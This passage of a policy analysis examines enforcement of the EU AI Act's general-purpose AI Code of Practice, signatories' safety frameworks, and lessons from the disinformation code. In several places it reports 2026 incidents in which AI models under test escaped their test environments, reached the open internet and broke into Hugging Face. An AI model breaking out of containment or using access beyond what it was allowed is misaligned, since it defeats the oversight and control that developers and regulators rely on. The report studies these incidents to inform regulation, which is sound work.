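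The Commission's power to fine OpenAI began on 2 August 2026, after the company's models had broken into Hugging Face. Article 55 already bound OpenAI at the time of the break-in, but the company could argue that the Commission cannot penalise it for conduct before 2 August. The Commission could avoid this argument by concentrating on conduct that continued after that date, such as leaving a flawed risk assessment uncorrected.

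### Whether the Act covers models under test

The larger obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thought it a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service, and said the legislators had never envisaged such escapes.

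The Act's structure supports this view. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. Since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes pre-release research models, a model that never leaves the company might not be covered.

The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this view best, because it covers risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its release and use. A company may also have to notify the Commission about the compute threshold before it finishes training a model. The Chapter likewise applies risk assessment and security measures throughout the model's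 life. These provisions would achieve much less if no duty began before release.

Bot Mutiny quotes a narrower position that a Commission official gave Euronews: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

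This position is easier to defend politically, but it is hard to find in the text. Under Article 2(8), the exemption depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, and an escape does not obviously count as doing so. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend to try out its models on Hugging Face.

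It may also matter which model did the damage. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the largest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that such models may still fall under the Act. The recitals offer some support, because they exempt a model used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model used only in experiments would probably be exempt, but one that a company uses to write or test the software it sells might not be.

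The Commission has a simpler argument if a model is on the market or later reaches it. It can ask whether the company's risk assessment for the released model took account of what happened during testing, without having to treat the test itself as the infringement.

### What a revised Code could settle

A revised Code could remove much of the uncertainty about what signatories have promised. It could define when a cybersecurity breach is serious, require reports on escapes from test environments, and specify how companies should contain models that can attack other systems. It could also state whether the commitments cover models that a company never intends to release. The Chapter requires a Model Report only when a company places a model on the market, so the AI Office may know very little about the most capable models that companies use internally.

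The drafters had no authority to decide how far the Act reaches. If Article 2(8) exempts testing, the Commission cannot fine a signatory for what happens during testing, whatever the Code contains. The signatory would risk losing only the benefits of signing. The Commission could publish its interpretation in guidelines, but the Court of Justice makes the final decision unless legislators amend the Act.

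A formal investigation could therefore lead to a court ruling on the exemption, which a revision of the Code could not. If the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic and the company appealed, the Court would have to interpret the exemption. That could take years, and the Commission might lose, but a defeat would at least show legislators what they had left out of the law.

The Commission does not seem to think the rules need changing. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace of AI development, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

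### Whether the AI Office has enough people

The AI Office needs staff who can read technical reports critically and test models themselves. In July 2025, the chairs called for 100 people in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in June 2026 that the unit had over 40, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, so it probably had less than half the staff the chairs wanted. The whole Office had more than 140, including people who do not work on safety.

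According to Virkkunen, most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise is more useful for the incidents of 2026 than it would be for a dispute about a biological risk test. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and can bring in outside experts for an evaluation. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers but needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise. Martino Lena reported that Hungary had proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

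Independent researchers had to bring the RubyGems case to light, and more staff in Brussels would not have discovered it. In October, members of the Scientific Panel told Virkkunen they were concerned that many incidents go unreported. The European Commission had called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how far humans can still monitor models, and how AI might improve itself.

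The chairs' proposed foresight unit might have held a similar discussion before July. Although it could not have seen what was happening inside OpenAI in May, it could have tracked how good models were becoming at escaping test environments, and the AI Office could have asked every signatory how it contained its models.

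## How far the Code goes beyond what developers already did

Enforcing the Code can change what developers do only if it requires more than they were already doing. When the Code came out, CSET judged that the Chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". When Anthropic announced that it would sign, it described the required Frameworks as building on its own safety policy. Both could be right, because a practice can be well established at one company and missing at most others.

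### Voluntary policies before the Code

The Framework that the Chapter requires is based directly on a kind of policy that some developers had already published. In 2023 METR proposed that developers set out in advance how they would test for dangerous abilities and respond to them, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more later made the same promise. By March 2025, 12 companies had published policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

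The Seoul commitments had no legal force. Six of the companies that made them still had no published safety policy in late 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One of the six was Mistral AI, which had signed the Code by then.

The 12 policies already contained much of the Chapter's structure. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Eleven described how the company would protect a model's weights, and nine gave a schedule for evaluations. Eight set conditions for halting a release, and seven set conditions for halting development.

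The policies differed more in the risks they covered. Almost all dealt with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but METR listed persuasion or manipulation only for OpenAI and Nvidia. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks when it revised its policy in April 2025. When the Code made harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks that July, Nvidia's was apparently the only one of the 12 policies that still covered it.

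### The search for precedents

In April 2025, a month after the third draft of the Code, Lily Stelling and colleagues published *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*. For each measure under the draft's 16 safety commitments, they looked for precedents in companies' public documents, such as safety policies and model cards. Their sample covered more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

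They warned that a match did not indicate legal compliance and took no position on whether the measures or the companies' policies were good. A matching passage may commit a company to much less than the measure requires. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 policy provided for independent evaluators "when warranted", whereas the third draft required them for every systemic risk unless an exemption applied.

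A company may also have done something once without promising to continue. In a 2022 research paper, Anthropic described open-ended testing, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. The final Chapter requires such testing for every systemic risk. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of the 12 companies' policies had no commitment to look for unknown risks, and the other three barely addressed it.

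That later study, from December 2025, scored the 12 policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions, but the scores do not measure compliance with it. The researchers meant the criteria as an ambitious benchmark that no company was likely to meet yet.

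They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing policy on every criterion. This helps to reconcile CSET's judgement with the precedents. Suppose the Code had ten measures and five of the 12 companies already followed each one. Every measure would have five precedents, yet the average company would follow only about four of the ten. The drafters could therefore write a demanding document by requiring every company to do what a few already did.

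Existing policies offer better examples for some parts of the Chapter than for others. On governance, such as risk officers and audits, the best existing policies together scored 75% against a median of 20%, so most companies had good examples to copy. On analysing and evaluating risk, the best policies together scored only 39%. The researchers suggested that the methods for this may not exist yet.

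### Six requirements compared with earlier practice

In the table, "common" means that most of the 12 companies had published something close to the requirement, "rare" means that only a few had, and "absent" means that none had. Google and xAI revised their policies while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so some of the evidence comes from the first months after the Code.

| Requirement in the final Chapter | Before July 2025 | Evidence |
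|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers based on a model's abilities (Measure 4.1) | Common | Nine of 12 policies had capability thresholds (METR) |
| Independent external evaluation before release (Appendix 3) | Rare | Anthropic (50%) and OpenAI (25%) scored highest on having outsiders repeat their tests, and both kept the choice to themselves (Stelling and colleagues) |
| Access for outside evaluators after release, with freedom to publish (Measure 3.5) | Absent, at least for the freedom to publish | All 12 scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings (Stelling and colleagues) |
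| Forecasts of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far (Measure 1.1) | Rare at best | Not among the nine common elements that METR identified |
| Detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable (Measure 7.2) | Rare | All 12 scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check (Stelling and colleagues) |
| Named responsibility for monitoring risk and for assuring the board (Measure 8.1) | Rare | Only Anthropic described a risk executive in detail, and seven of 12 scored 0% on internal audit (Stelling and colleagues) |

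The evidence on forecasts is the weakest, because a company could have made them even if they were not a common element. The first row also slightly understates how demanding the Code is, because the Chapter requires measurable tiers, while Microsoft, for instance, had chosen qualitative thresholds because they were more flexible.

The fifth row understates how much companies had done about release decisions. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to proceed with a model. They had a procedure for making the decision but had not defined how much risk was too much.

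On paper, the Code went furthest beyond existing practice in requirements that limit a company's control over what others learn about its model. Under Measure 3.5, for example, a signatory must give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of its released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they meet certain conditions, and it can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

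### What signatories changed in their published documents

OpenAI's documents show the Code's influence most directly. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers all four risks the Code specifies, whereas the April 2025 policy tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also committed to deciding every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models, and cited the Code's appendix on similarly safe models as one ground for leaving them unchanged. The board of its Irish subsidiary now oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. If a yearly review finds that OpenAI has departed from its commitments under the Code, the company will draw up a plan to correct this.

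The substance changed less. The new framework's second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of the April 2025 policy almost word for word. Under it, OpenAI "may" ask for input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, which is no firmer than before. The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Chapter requires them for every specified risk. OpenAI called its approach "exploratory" and argued that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. The full version that the AI Office receives may contain more.

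OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, describes how the company supports the Code. Most of the practices it lists are older than the Code: testing before release, system cards, a network of outside testers and a public model specification. The only safety measure it links specifically to the Code is the Frontier Governance Framework. This supports the view that the Code mainly records existing practice, though a company has a reason to present itself as having been responsible all along.

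Anthropic likewise has two documents, a voluntary policy and a separate one for legal compliance. It published the compliance document, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, and wrote that much of it had evolved from practices the company had followed for years. The framework covered cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation.

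In February 2026, however, version 3 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped an important promise to pause development regardless of what competitors did. Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic explained this change at length in public, unlike some other companies that had weakened their policies. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as the latest.

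Google released version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, about two months after the Code. It added harmful manipulation to its list of risks, which brought the list closer to the Code's. In other respects the new version was vaguer than version 2.0, from earlier that year:

- Version 2.0 set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration compared with "historical rates".
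- Version 2.0 named three internal councils with a role in governance. Version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function".
- Version 3.0 allows Google to justify a release partly by how little risk the model adds to that of competitors' models. Version 2.0 had no such clause.

The second change is hard to reconcile with Commitment 8, which requires signatories to define who is responsible for what. Google may have named the councils in the confidential Framework it gives the AI Office, but its public disclosures became less specific after the Code came out.

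xAI, which signed only the Chapter, also weakened its policy. In its February 2025 draft, it committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. The August version no longer contains this commitment, and "may" replaced "would" in several places. Stelling and colleagues also reported that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from the draft, after it had released a model, Grok 4, that exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

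Meta, which refused to sign the Code, has a mixed record. METR's comparison, updated in December 2025, lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks for Meta's policy. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared company policies with the Code's measures and found no mention of internal or external audits at Meta or xAI. But Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21%, slightly more than Google's 20% and xAI's 16%, partly because Meta had described in detail how its models might cause a catastrophe. Meta also published a fuller framework in the first half of 2026.

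### Independent scores since adoption

METR's two comparisons, from March and December 2025, cover the same 12 companies. The number of policies with conditions for halting a release rose from eight to nine, and the number with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight. The number with some form of accountability rose from ten to 12. The number with capability thresholds stayed at nine, and the number with full testing of a model's abilities stayed at seven. These changes are small, and some may reflect how METR classified the policies.

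The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that companies' safety practices still fell short of emerging standards, including the Code. Outside reviewers grade the companies for the index. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, so its conclusions deserve some caution, but Stelling and colleagues independently found many of the same gaps.

The next edition, from July 2026, used evidence collected up to 3 June. No company scored above a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, where an A is worth 4. The grades also cover matters outside the Code, such as plans for much more powerful AI, so they are only a rough guide to compliance.

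Meta, which did not sign the Code, rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI, which did, fell from fourth to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral AI, another signatory, received an F. If signing made a large difference, signatories should have gained on Meta. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the AI Act binds Meta whether or not it has signed, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. Still, it suggests that outsiders can learn little about the quality of a company's safety work from whether it signed.

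The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as deadlines in the EU and the US approached. It described the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

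Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. In July 2025 this resembled promises that several companies had already made. A year later it was stricter than some of their voluntary policies, because those policies had changed and the Code had not. A code that only records good practice can therefore still matter if companies would otherwise retreat from it. Anthropic made a similar argument for California's law, writing that formal requirements stop companies from quietly abandoning voluntary commitments. The Code's protection is limited, however, because each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

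### California, New York and competition

California law also gave companies a new reason to publish safety frameworks. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Code requires publication only under certain conditions, so California's law is often the more likely cause when a company publishes a framework.

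The dates fit this explanation for Anthropic. It published its compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and presented it mainly as a response to that law. OpenAI published its framework almost five months after California's deadline and two months before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI named both California's law and the Code when it announced the framework. The framework's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, figures that come from California's law.

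New York's RAISE Act, a similar law signed in December 2025, may also have encouraged companies to prepare such documents. But it is a weaker explanation for what they had published by mid-2026, and OpenAI's framework does not mention it.

The Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which California's SB 53 does not include among its catastrophic risks. Developers' treatment of this risk can therefore help separate the Code's effect from California's. Anthropic left manipulation out of the compliance framework it prepared for SB 53 and added it later. OpenAI had dropped persuasion in April 2025, before the final Code, but included manipulation in the framework it wrote for both sets of rules. Google added manipulation within months of the Code's publication. Any of the three might have acted for its own reasons, but together these additions are the best public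 evidence that the Code changed what signatories cover.

The evidence that the Code changed what signatories do about manipulation is weaker. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that it was still in the early stages of developing a way to assess this risk. In METR's December 2025 comparison, the policies of Amazon and Microsoft, which had also signed the Code, did not include manipulation.

OpenAI's six-monthly check of its Model Reports is also easy to trace to the Code, since it applies only to models covered by the AI Act. But Microsoft had already promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, so the Code seems to have spread this practice from one company to another.

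Competition partly explains why some policies became weaker. In addition to Google's clause on competitors' models, Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was ahead in developing dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. The Code has not stopped companies from keeping marginal-risk clauses like Google's and Anthropic's. The AI Office has only asked signatories to reserve them for exceptional circumstances.

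### What public documents cannot show

All these comparisons concern what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that a company may do more internally than it discloses, or fail to do what it has promised. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment existed, without judging how well it would work, so a company could get credit for a threshold set far too high to catch a dangerous model.

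Signatories to the Code send their full Frameworks and Model Reports only to the AI Office. If the Code had led a company to double the time it spends testing for biological risk, the company's public summary might not mention this. Public documents therefore probably understate the Code's effect relative to that of California's law, which requires companies to publish.

They can also make a company look safer than it is. In the framework it published on 28 May 2026, OpenAI said that its models run in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections "by default", and listed this among its security measures. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal teams had noticed, at about the time the framework was published, that models under test were reaching the open internet. The statement may have been accurate, since "by default" allows exceptions, but a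 reader of the framework could not have known that the isolation was failing.

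## Whether the Code meets the conditions for learning from practice

Companies' public documents show some of what the Code may have changed, but not whether companies and regulators have what they need to improve it. Experimentalist governance, a theory of regulation, addresses that question. Charles Sabel of Columbia Law School and Jonathan Zeitlin, a scholar of EU policy, developed it from how the EU regulates electricity, water, food safety and many other fields.

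### Sabel and Zeitlin's theory

Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define this form of governance by four elements:

1. Central and local bodies, together with outside stakeholders, set broad goals and ways to measure progress, and treat both as provisional.
2. The local bodies have wide discretion over how to pursue the goals.
3. In return, they report regularly on their results and take part in a peer review, which compares them with others who have tried different means.
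4. The participants periodically revise the goals, measures and procedures in response to what the review finds.

*Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2007) describes how EU law on environmental impact assessment has been through a full cycle of rule-making, review and revision. Since 1985, a directive has required member states to examine the environmental effects of certain projects before approving them, but has left them considerable flexibility in how they do so. The Commission reports on the results every five years. It found that project developers often failed to consider alternatives, such as another site. An amended directive then required them to describe the main alternatives they had studied and explain their choice.

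Sabel and Zeitlin consider the conditions for learning from practice quite minimal. The people involved must recognise that they don't know how to achieve their goals (strategic uncertainty), and no single actor can have the power to impose a solution on the rest.

Participants also need a reason to take part honestly, since they could otherwise attend meetings as a formality or report only flattering results. The main way to give them one is a penalty default, a rule that applies if the parties don't cooperate and that they all like less than what they could agree on. The idea comes from contract law. A rule might say that a seller who delivers late owes compensation only for foreseeable losses, unless the contract says otherwise. A buyer whose factory would stand idle without one part then has a reason to tell the seller before they sign, and they can bargain with that in mind.

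AI safety meets the condition of uncertainty, as signatories acknowledge in Recital 6 of the Chapter. It only partly meets the condition about power. The AI Office can't work out safety methods for these models on its own, and no developer can dictate to the others, but a handful of companies have most of the knowledge.

The four elements are functions that different institutions can perform, so the Code doesn't need a formal peer review to qualify. A code could have all four elements and still fail to reduce risk. Sabel and Zeitlin described how the designers of these systems intended them to work, and did not try to assess how effective they were.

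### Goals and measures of progress

The Chapter's goal of assessing and mitigating systemic risk is broad enough to cover new kinds of AI. For example, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which applies the Chapter to AI systems that act on their own, found that the capabilities and risk sources the Chapter covers already include adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems.

The specific objectives of the Code as a whole, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, are narrower. They are to guide providers in demonstrating compliance and to ensure that providers comply. Neither objective commits anyone to finding out whether compliance makes models safer.

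The Code also has no agreed measures of progress, because the chairs removed the key performance indicators that *Article 56* allows for.

In this theory, a vague goal is acceptable at the start if the participants make it more precise later. The EU's Water Framework Directive of 2000 required "good" water status by 2015 but did not fully define the term. National officials and the Commission then worked out indicators in joint working groups and treated the resulting guidance as "living documents". The AI Office and the signatories could develop indicators in the same way, such as the share of serious incidents that a company's own monitoring detected before outsiders did. The chairs feared that companies would game such indicators. Gaming is less of a problem if everyone expects to replace an indicator once it stops being informative.

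### Discretion for companies

The Code satisfies this element best, because companies choose their own tests and decide how much risk is acceptable. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, applied the theory to the whole AI Act and called the Act "a laboratory of collective learning". Crum argued that developers keep considerable freedom to regulate their own practices if they document and justify their choices. On this view, the EU involves companies in writing codes of practice because it would otherwise struggle to keep up with their expertise.

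Crum's main question was whether other countries would copy the Act, and how much the law leaves open matters to that question. But learning from practice requires more than leaving choices open. If ten companies test for biological risk in ten different ways and nobody compares the results, each will know only how its own method performed.

Sabel and Zeitlin also argue that those who carry out the rules should have enough autonomy to propose changes to them. Recital 6 encourages companies to find better methods, but the Chapter has no procedure for submitting one to the AI Office, and the Office has no duty to answer.

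### Reporting and comparison

Signatories report a great deal to the AI Office, but there is no peer review. In the theory, peer review matters because a regulator that doesn't know what it wants can't check a report against a rule. It can only ask for an explanation, and telling a good explanation from a poor one takes someone with knowledge similar to the company's. For AI models, those people mostly work for other developers or for independent evaluators, who see a company's Model Report only if the company chooses to show them.

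Even the AI Office has difficulty comparing companies, since they use different tests and formats. Measure 3.4 in the European Commission's text of the Chapter makes this harder by letting companies estimate risk in words, numbers or both.

The Signatory Taskforce comes closest to a peer review, and it resembles a forum that worked well in water policy, the Common Implementation Strategy. National water officials and the Commission set up that forum in 2001, although the Water Framework Directive had not mentioned it. Like the Taskforce, it began informally and could not issue binding rules, though some of its guidance could later become binding through a separate procedure. But member states reported regularly on their progress and the Commission reviewed it using scoreboards, whereas Taskforce members exchange views without comparing results in this way.

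Unlike water authorities, developers are also competitors, and a company will be reluctant to show a rival how its safeguards failed. An outside body can compare the companies instead. Sabel and Zeitlin describe how this happened in forestry, where the Forest Stewardship Council competes with industry-led certification schemes. Retailers, government purchasing agencies and industry associations publicly compared the schemes, and their standards moved closer together. The industry schemes became stricter, and the Council made its certification cheaper and more practical.

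The AI Office could publish a yearly comparison without naming companies, and ask members of the Scientific Panel to review the evidence in confidence. This would take staff time. The Digital Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 64 of the Act (official text on EUR-Lex) that requires the Office to receive adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure. Legislators wrote that paragraph with enforcement in mind, but the same staff would need to read the reports for both enforcement and the comparison.

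### Revision in the light of results

The AI Office has promised to review the Code every two years. That review is not yet due, so the lack of a revised text in December 2026 does not mean that this element has failed. However, no rule requires the Office to base the review on what companies have reported. For environmental impact assessment, by contrast, the Commission had to report on how the directive was working, and it drew on those reports when it proposed amendments.

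The Act sets fixed dates for other reviews. Article 112, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to evaluate how the AI Office functions by 2 August 2028 and to report on the whole Act a year later. By August 2028, the Commission must also evaluate the voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk, and it must repeat this every three years. The Article sets no such date for the Code of Practice, although the Code concerns the most capable models.

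*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a tool to help companies comply while outside bodies develop technical standards. Officials who also see the Code as temporary might prefer to save improvements for the standards, although the people writing those standards will not see the Model Reports.

### Whether anything works as a penalty default

Sabel and Zeitlin's main European example is the Florence Forum, where regulators, electricity companies, consumer groups and others have met since 1998 to work out common rules for the EU electricity market. When the talks were in danger of stalling, the Commission threatened to use competition law. Participants feared this because competition law deals with cases one at a time and after the fact, and cannot produce detailed rules for a power grid.

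On this account, the threat works because the official solution would be so bad. If an authority could write a nearly acceptable rule on its own, companies would only be bargaining over improvements to it, which political scientists call bargaining "in the shadow of hierarchy".

Direct enforcement of the AI Act partly fits the theory. Both the Commission and companies have reason to prefer the Code. Without it, the Commission would have to argue case by case about what the short duties in Article 55 require, and companies could not be sure in advance what the Commission would accept.

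The threat of fines is still fairly weak. Crum expected them only at the end of a long process in which companies have several chances to respond. Suppose a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion sees a 2% chance of the maximum fine, €600 million. The expected cost is €12 million, about five hours' revenue. A week after the Code came out, Prović (2025) argued in *From Code to Compliance* that its success would depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it. Uuk similarly wrote in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* that the real test would come once the Commission had to use its powers. Formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic would make companies take the threat more seriously.

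Enforcement also encourages only part of what the theory requires, because it gives companies a reason to sign and follow the Code but little reason to help improve it. A signatory that reports the minimum and opposes every revision has the same recognised way to show compliance as one that openly reports its failures.

Companies would have more to fear from common rules under Article 56(9), because officials would write them with less technical knowledge than the companies have. But the threat is less credible because the Commission would first have to declare its own Code inadequate. In the Florence Forum, by contrast, the Commission could bring a competition case without dismantling the Forum.

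The Commission's former power to give the Code "general validity" was closer to the shadow of hierarchy, because it would have imposed a text that most large developers could already work with. Without that power, a company has less to lose by rejecting a revision.

A smaller threat might work better. The AI Office could announce that it will use its power to request information to send each signatory a long questionnaire unless they all agree on a common reporting format by a certain date. Companies would rather avoid the questionnaires, and the Office would rather not read a separate set of answers from each company. As in the contract example, the default would push the better-informed side to disclose what it knows in a useful form.

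### A code that has been revised

The EU's code on disinformation is an example of a voluntary code that companies and the Commission have revised. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the first version in October 2018. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* describes this as the first time the industry had agreed on self-regulatory standards against disinformation.

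The companies then reported on what they had done. In an assessment of the code's first period, published in September 2020, the Commission found that signatories applied the code inconsistently across platforms and member states and had no uniform definitions. It also found that the code had gaps and lacked indicators for judging whether the companies' measures worked. In guidance from May 2021, the Commission asked for a stronger code that would do more to cut off advertising income from disinformation, give researchers better access to data, extend fact-checking, and include a proper monitoring system.

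In June 2022 the signatories presented a new version with 128 measures, a permanent task force and a public website for their reports, the Transparency Centre. The task force was to set up a rapid response system for elections and crises, and "structural indicators" to help assess the code's impact, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (2025). Large platforms report every six months and other signatories once a year (European Commission, *Code of Conduct on Disinformation signatories publish their latest reports*, 2025).

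Up to this point, the code had developed much as the theory predicts. Reporting exposed weaknesses, the Commission identified them publicly, and the next version dealt with many of them. The second code came 44 months after the first and 21 months after the assessment. At the same pace, a revised AI Code would appear in March 2029.

Progress was harder to measure. In February 2025, more than two and a half years after the new code, the Commission and a board of national regulators were still calling on signatories to implement the structural indicators.

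That month they also agreed to convert the code into a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, effective 1 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission endorses integration of voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*, full adherence may count as an appropriate way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks that the law requires them to address, and independent auditors check every year whether these platforms have kept their commitments.

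### What the platforms cut before the audits

Twitter, now X, left the EU's disinformation code in 2023. The other large platforms stayed but reduced their commitments in early 2025. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) counted the commitments in each part of that code, apparently counting a commitment once for each platform that made it.

| Part of the code | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
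|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Advertising | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Empowering users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 145 | 111 | −23% |
| Integrity of services | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Transparency Centre | 154 | 139 | −10% |
| Permanent task force | 66 | 63 | −5% |
| Total | 855 | 586 | −31% |

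The platforms kept almost all their commitments to the task force and the Transparency Centre. Their largest cuts were to commitments on fact-checking, political advertising and support for researchers, which would change what users see or what outsiders can find out. Companies can therefore withdraw from much of a code's substance while its meetings and reporting website continue.

Google and YouTube dropped their fact-checking commitments in January 2025. According to EFCSN (2025), a European network of fact-checkers, this would let YouTube avoid an audit of those commitments. Microsoft also withdrew from all the fact-checking measures. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* found that the platforms gave mostly vague or insufficient reasons for the cuts.

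EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) covers the platforms' reports for the second half of 2024. It found that some of the platforms now abandoning commitments had ignored them for years while still presenting themselves as signatories. The network considered the code itself still fit for purpose. Platforms pay some fact-checkers for their work, so fact-checkers have an interest in these commitments. Both groups are also signatories of the code. But each platform's list of commitments is public, so anyone can check the count.

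The timing suggests that companies promised less because auditors were going to check their promises. It doesn't prove this, because political opposition to fact-checking had also grown in the United States by then, and Meta announced in the same month that it would end its fact-checking programme there.

### Where the comparison fails

Signatories of the disinformation code choose which commitments to accept, as the European Commission's *Signatories of the 2022 Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation* explains. A company that signs the AI Code's Safety and Security Chapter accepts all ten of its commitments. It can decline a whole chapter, as xAI did with the other two chapters, but it can't drop outside evaluation and keep the rest, so the 2025 cuts under the disinformation code could not happen in the same way under the AI Code.

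The signatories of the 2022 disinformation code wrote it themselves, while independent experts wrote the AI Code. The Commission did not endorse the disinformation code at the time, but it found the AI Code adequate within a month.

The first disinformation code came four years before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, so it had no specific law behind it. The AI Act came before the AI Code, so developers knew from the start that they would have legal duties whether or not they signed. This should make leaving the Code less attractive, although the platforms made their cuts when the Digital Services Act already applied to them.

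The Code of Conduct on Disinformation is in one respect better designed for learning than the AI Code. Its reports are public, and its signatories include fact-checkers, research groups and Reporters Without Borders. Outsiders could count the cuts and object to them within months. If an AI developer loosened a threshold in its confidential Framework, only the AI Office would be sure to find out.

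### Whether the Code can ask for more than companies will accept

Critics of codes written with industry argue that such codes require only what companies are willing to sign. The drafting of the AI Code partly supports this criticism, because the chairs removed the indicators and relaxed other provisions that companies had objected to. The OECD calls the Code "a co-regulatory instrument", and a regulator that needs the cooperation of the companies it supervises can't easily ignore them.

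The record doesn't fit a strict version of this argument. The Chapter protects outside evaluators who publish their findings. None of the safety policies that Stelling and colleagues scored had promised this, yet the largest developers except Meta signed the Chapter. Companies may accept a demanding text because they want predictable supervision, or because it also binds their competitors.

Sabel and Zeitlin would add that companies' preferences can change, because in their theory discussion and comparison lead participants to reconsider their own interests. Before the summer of 2026, a developer might have seen a duty to report escapes from test environments as only a burden. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since disclosed that their models reached outside systems during tests, so each now has more reason to want early warning of how such escapes happen elsewhere.

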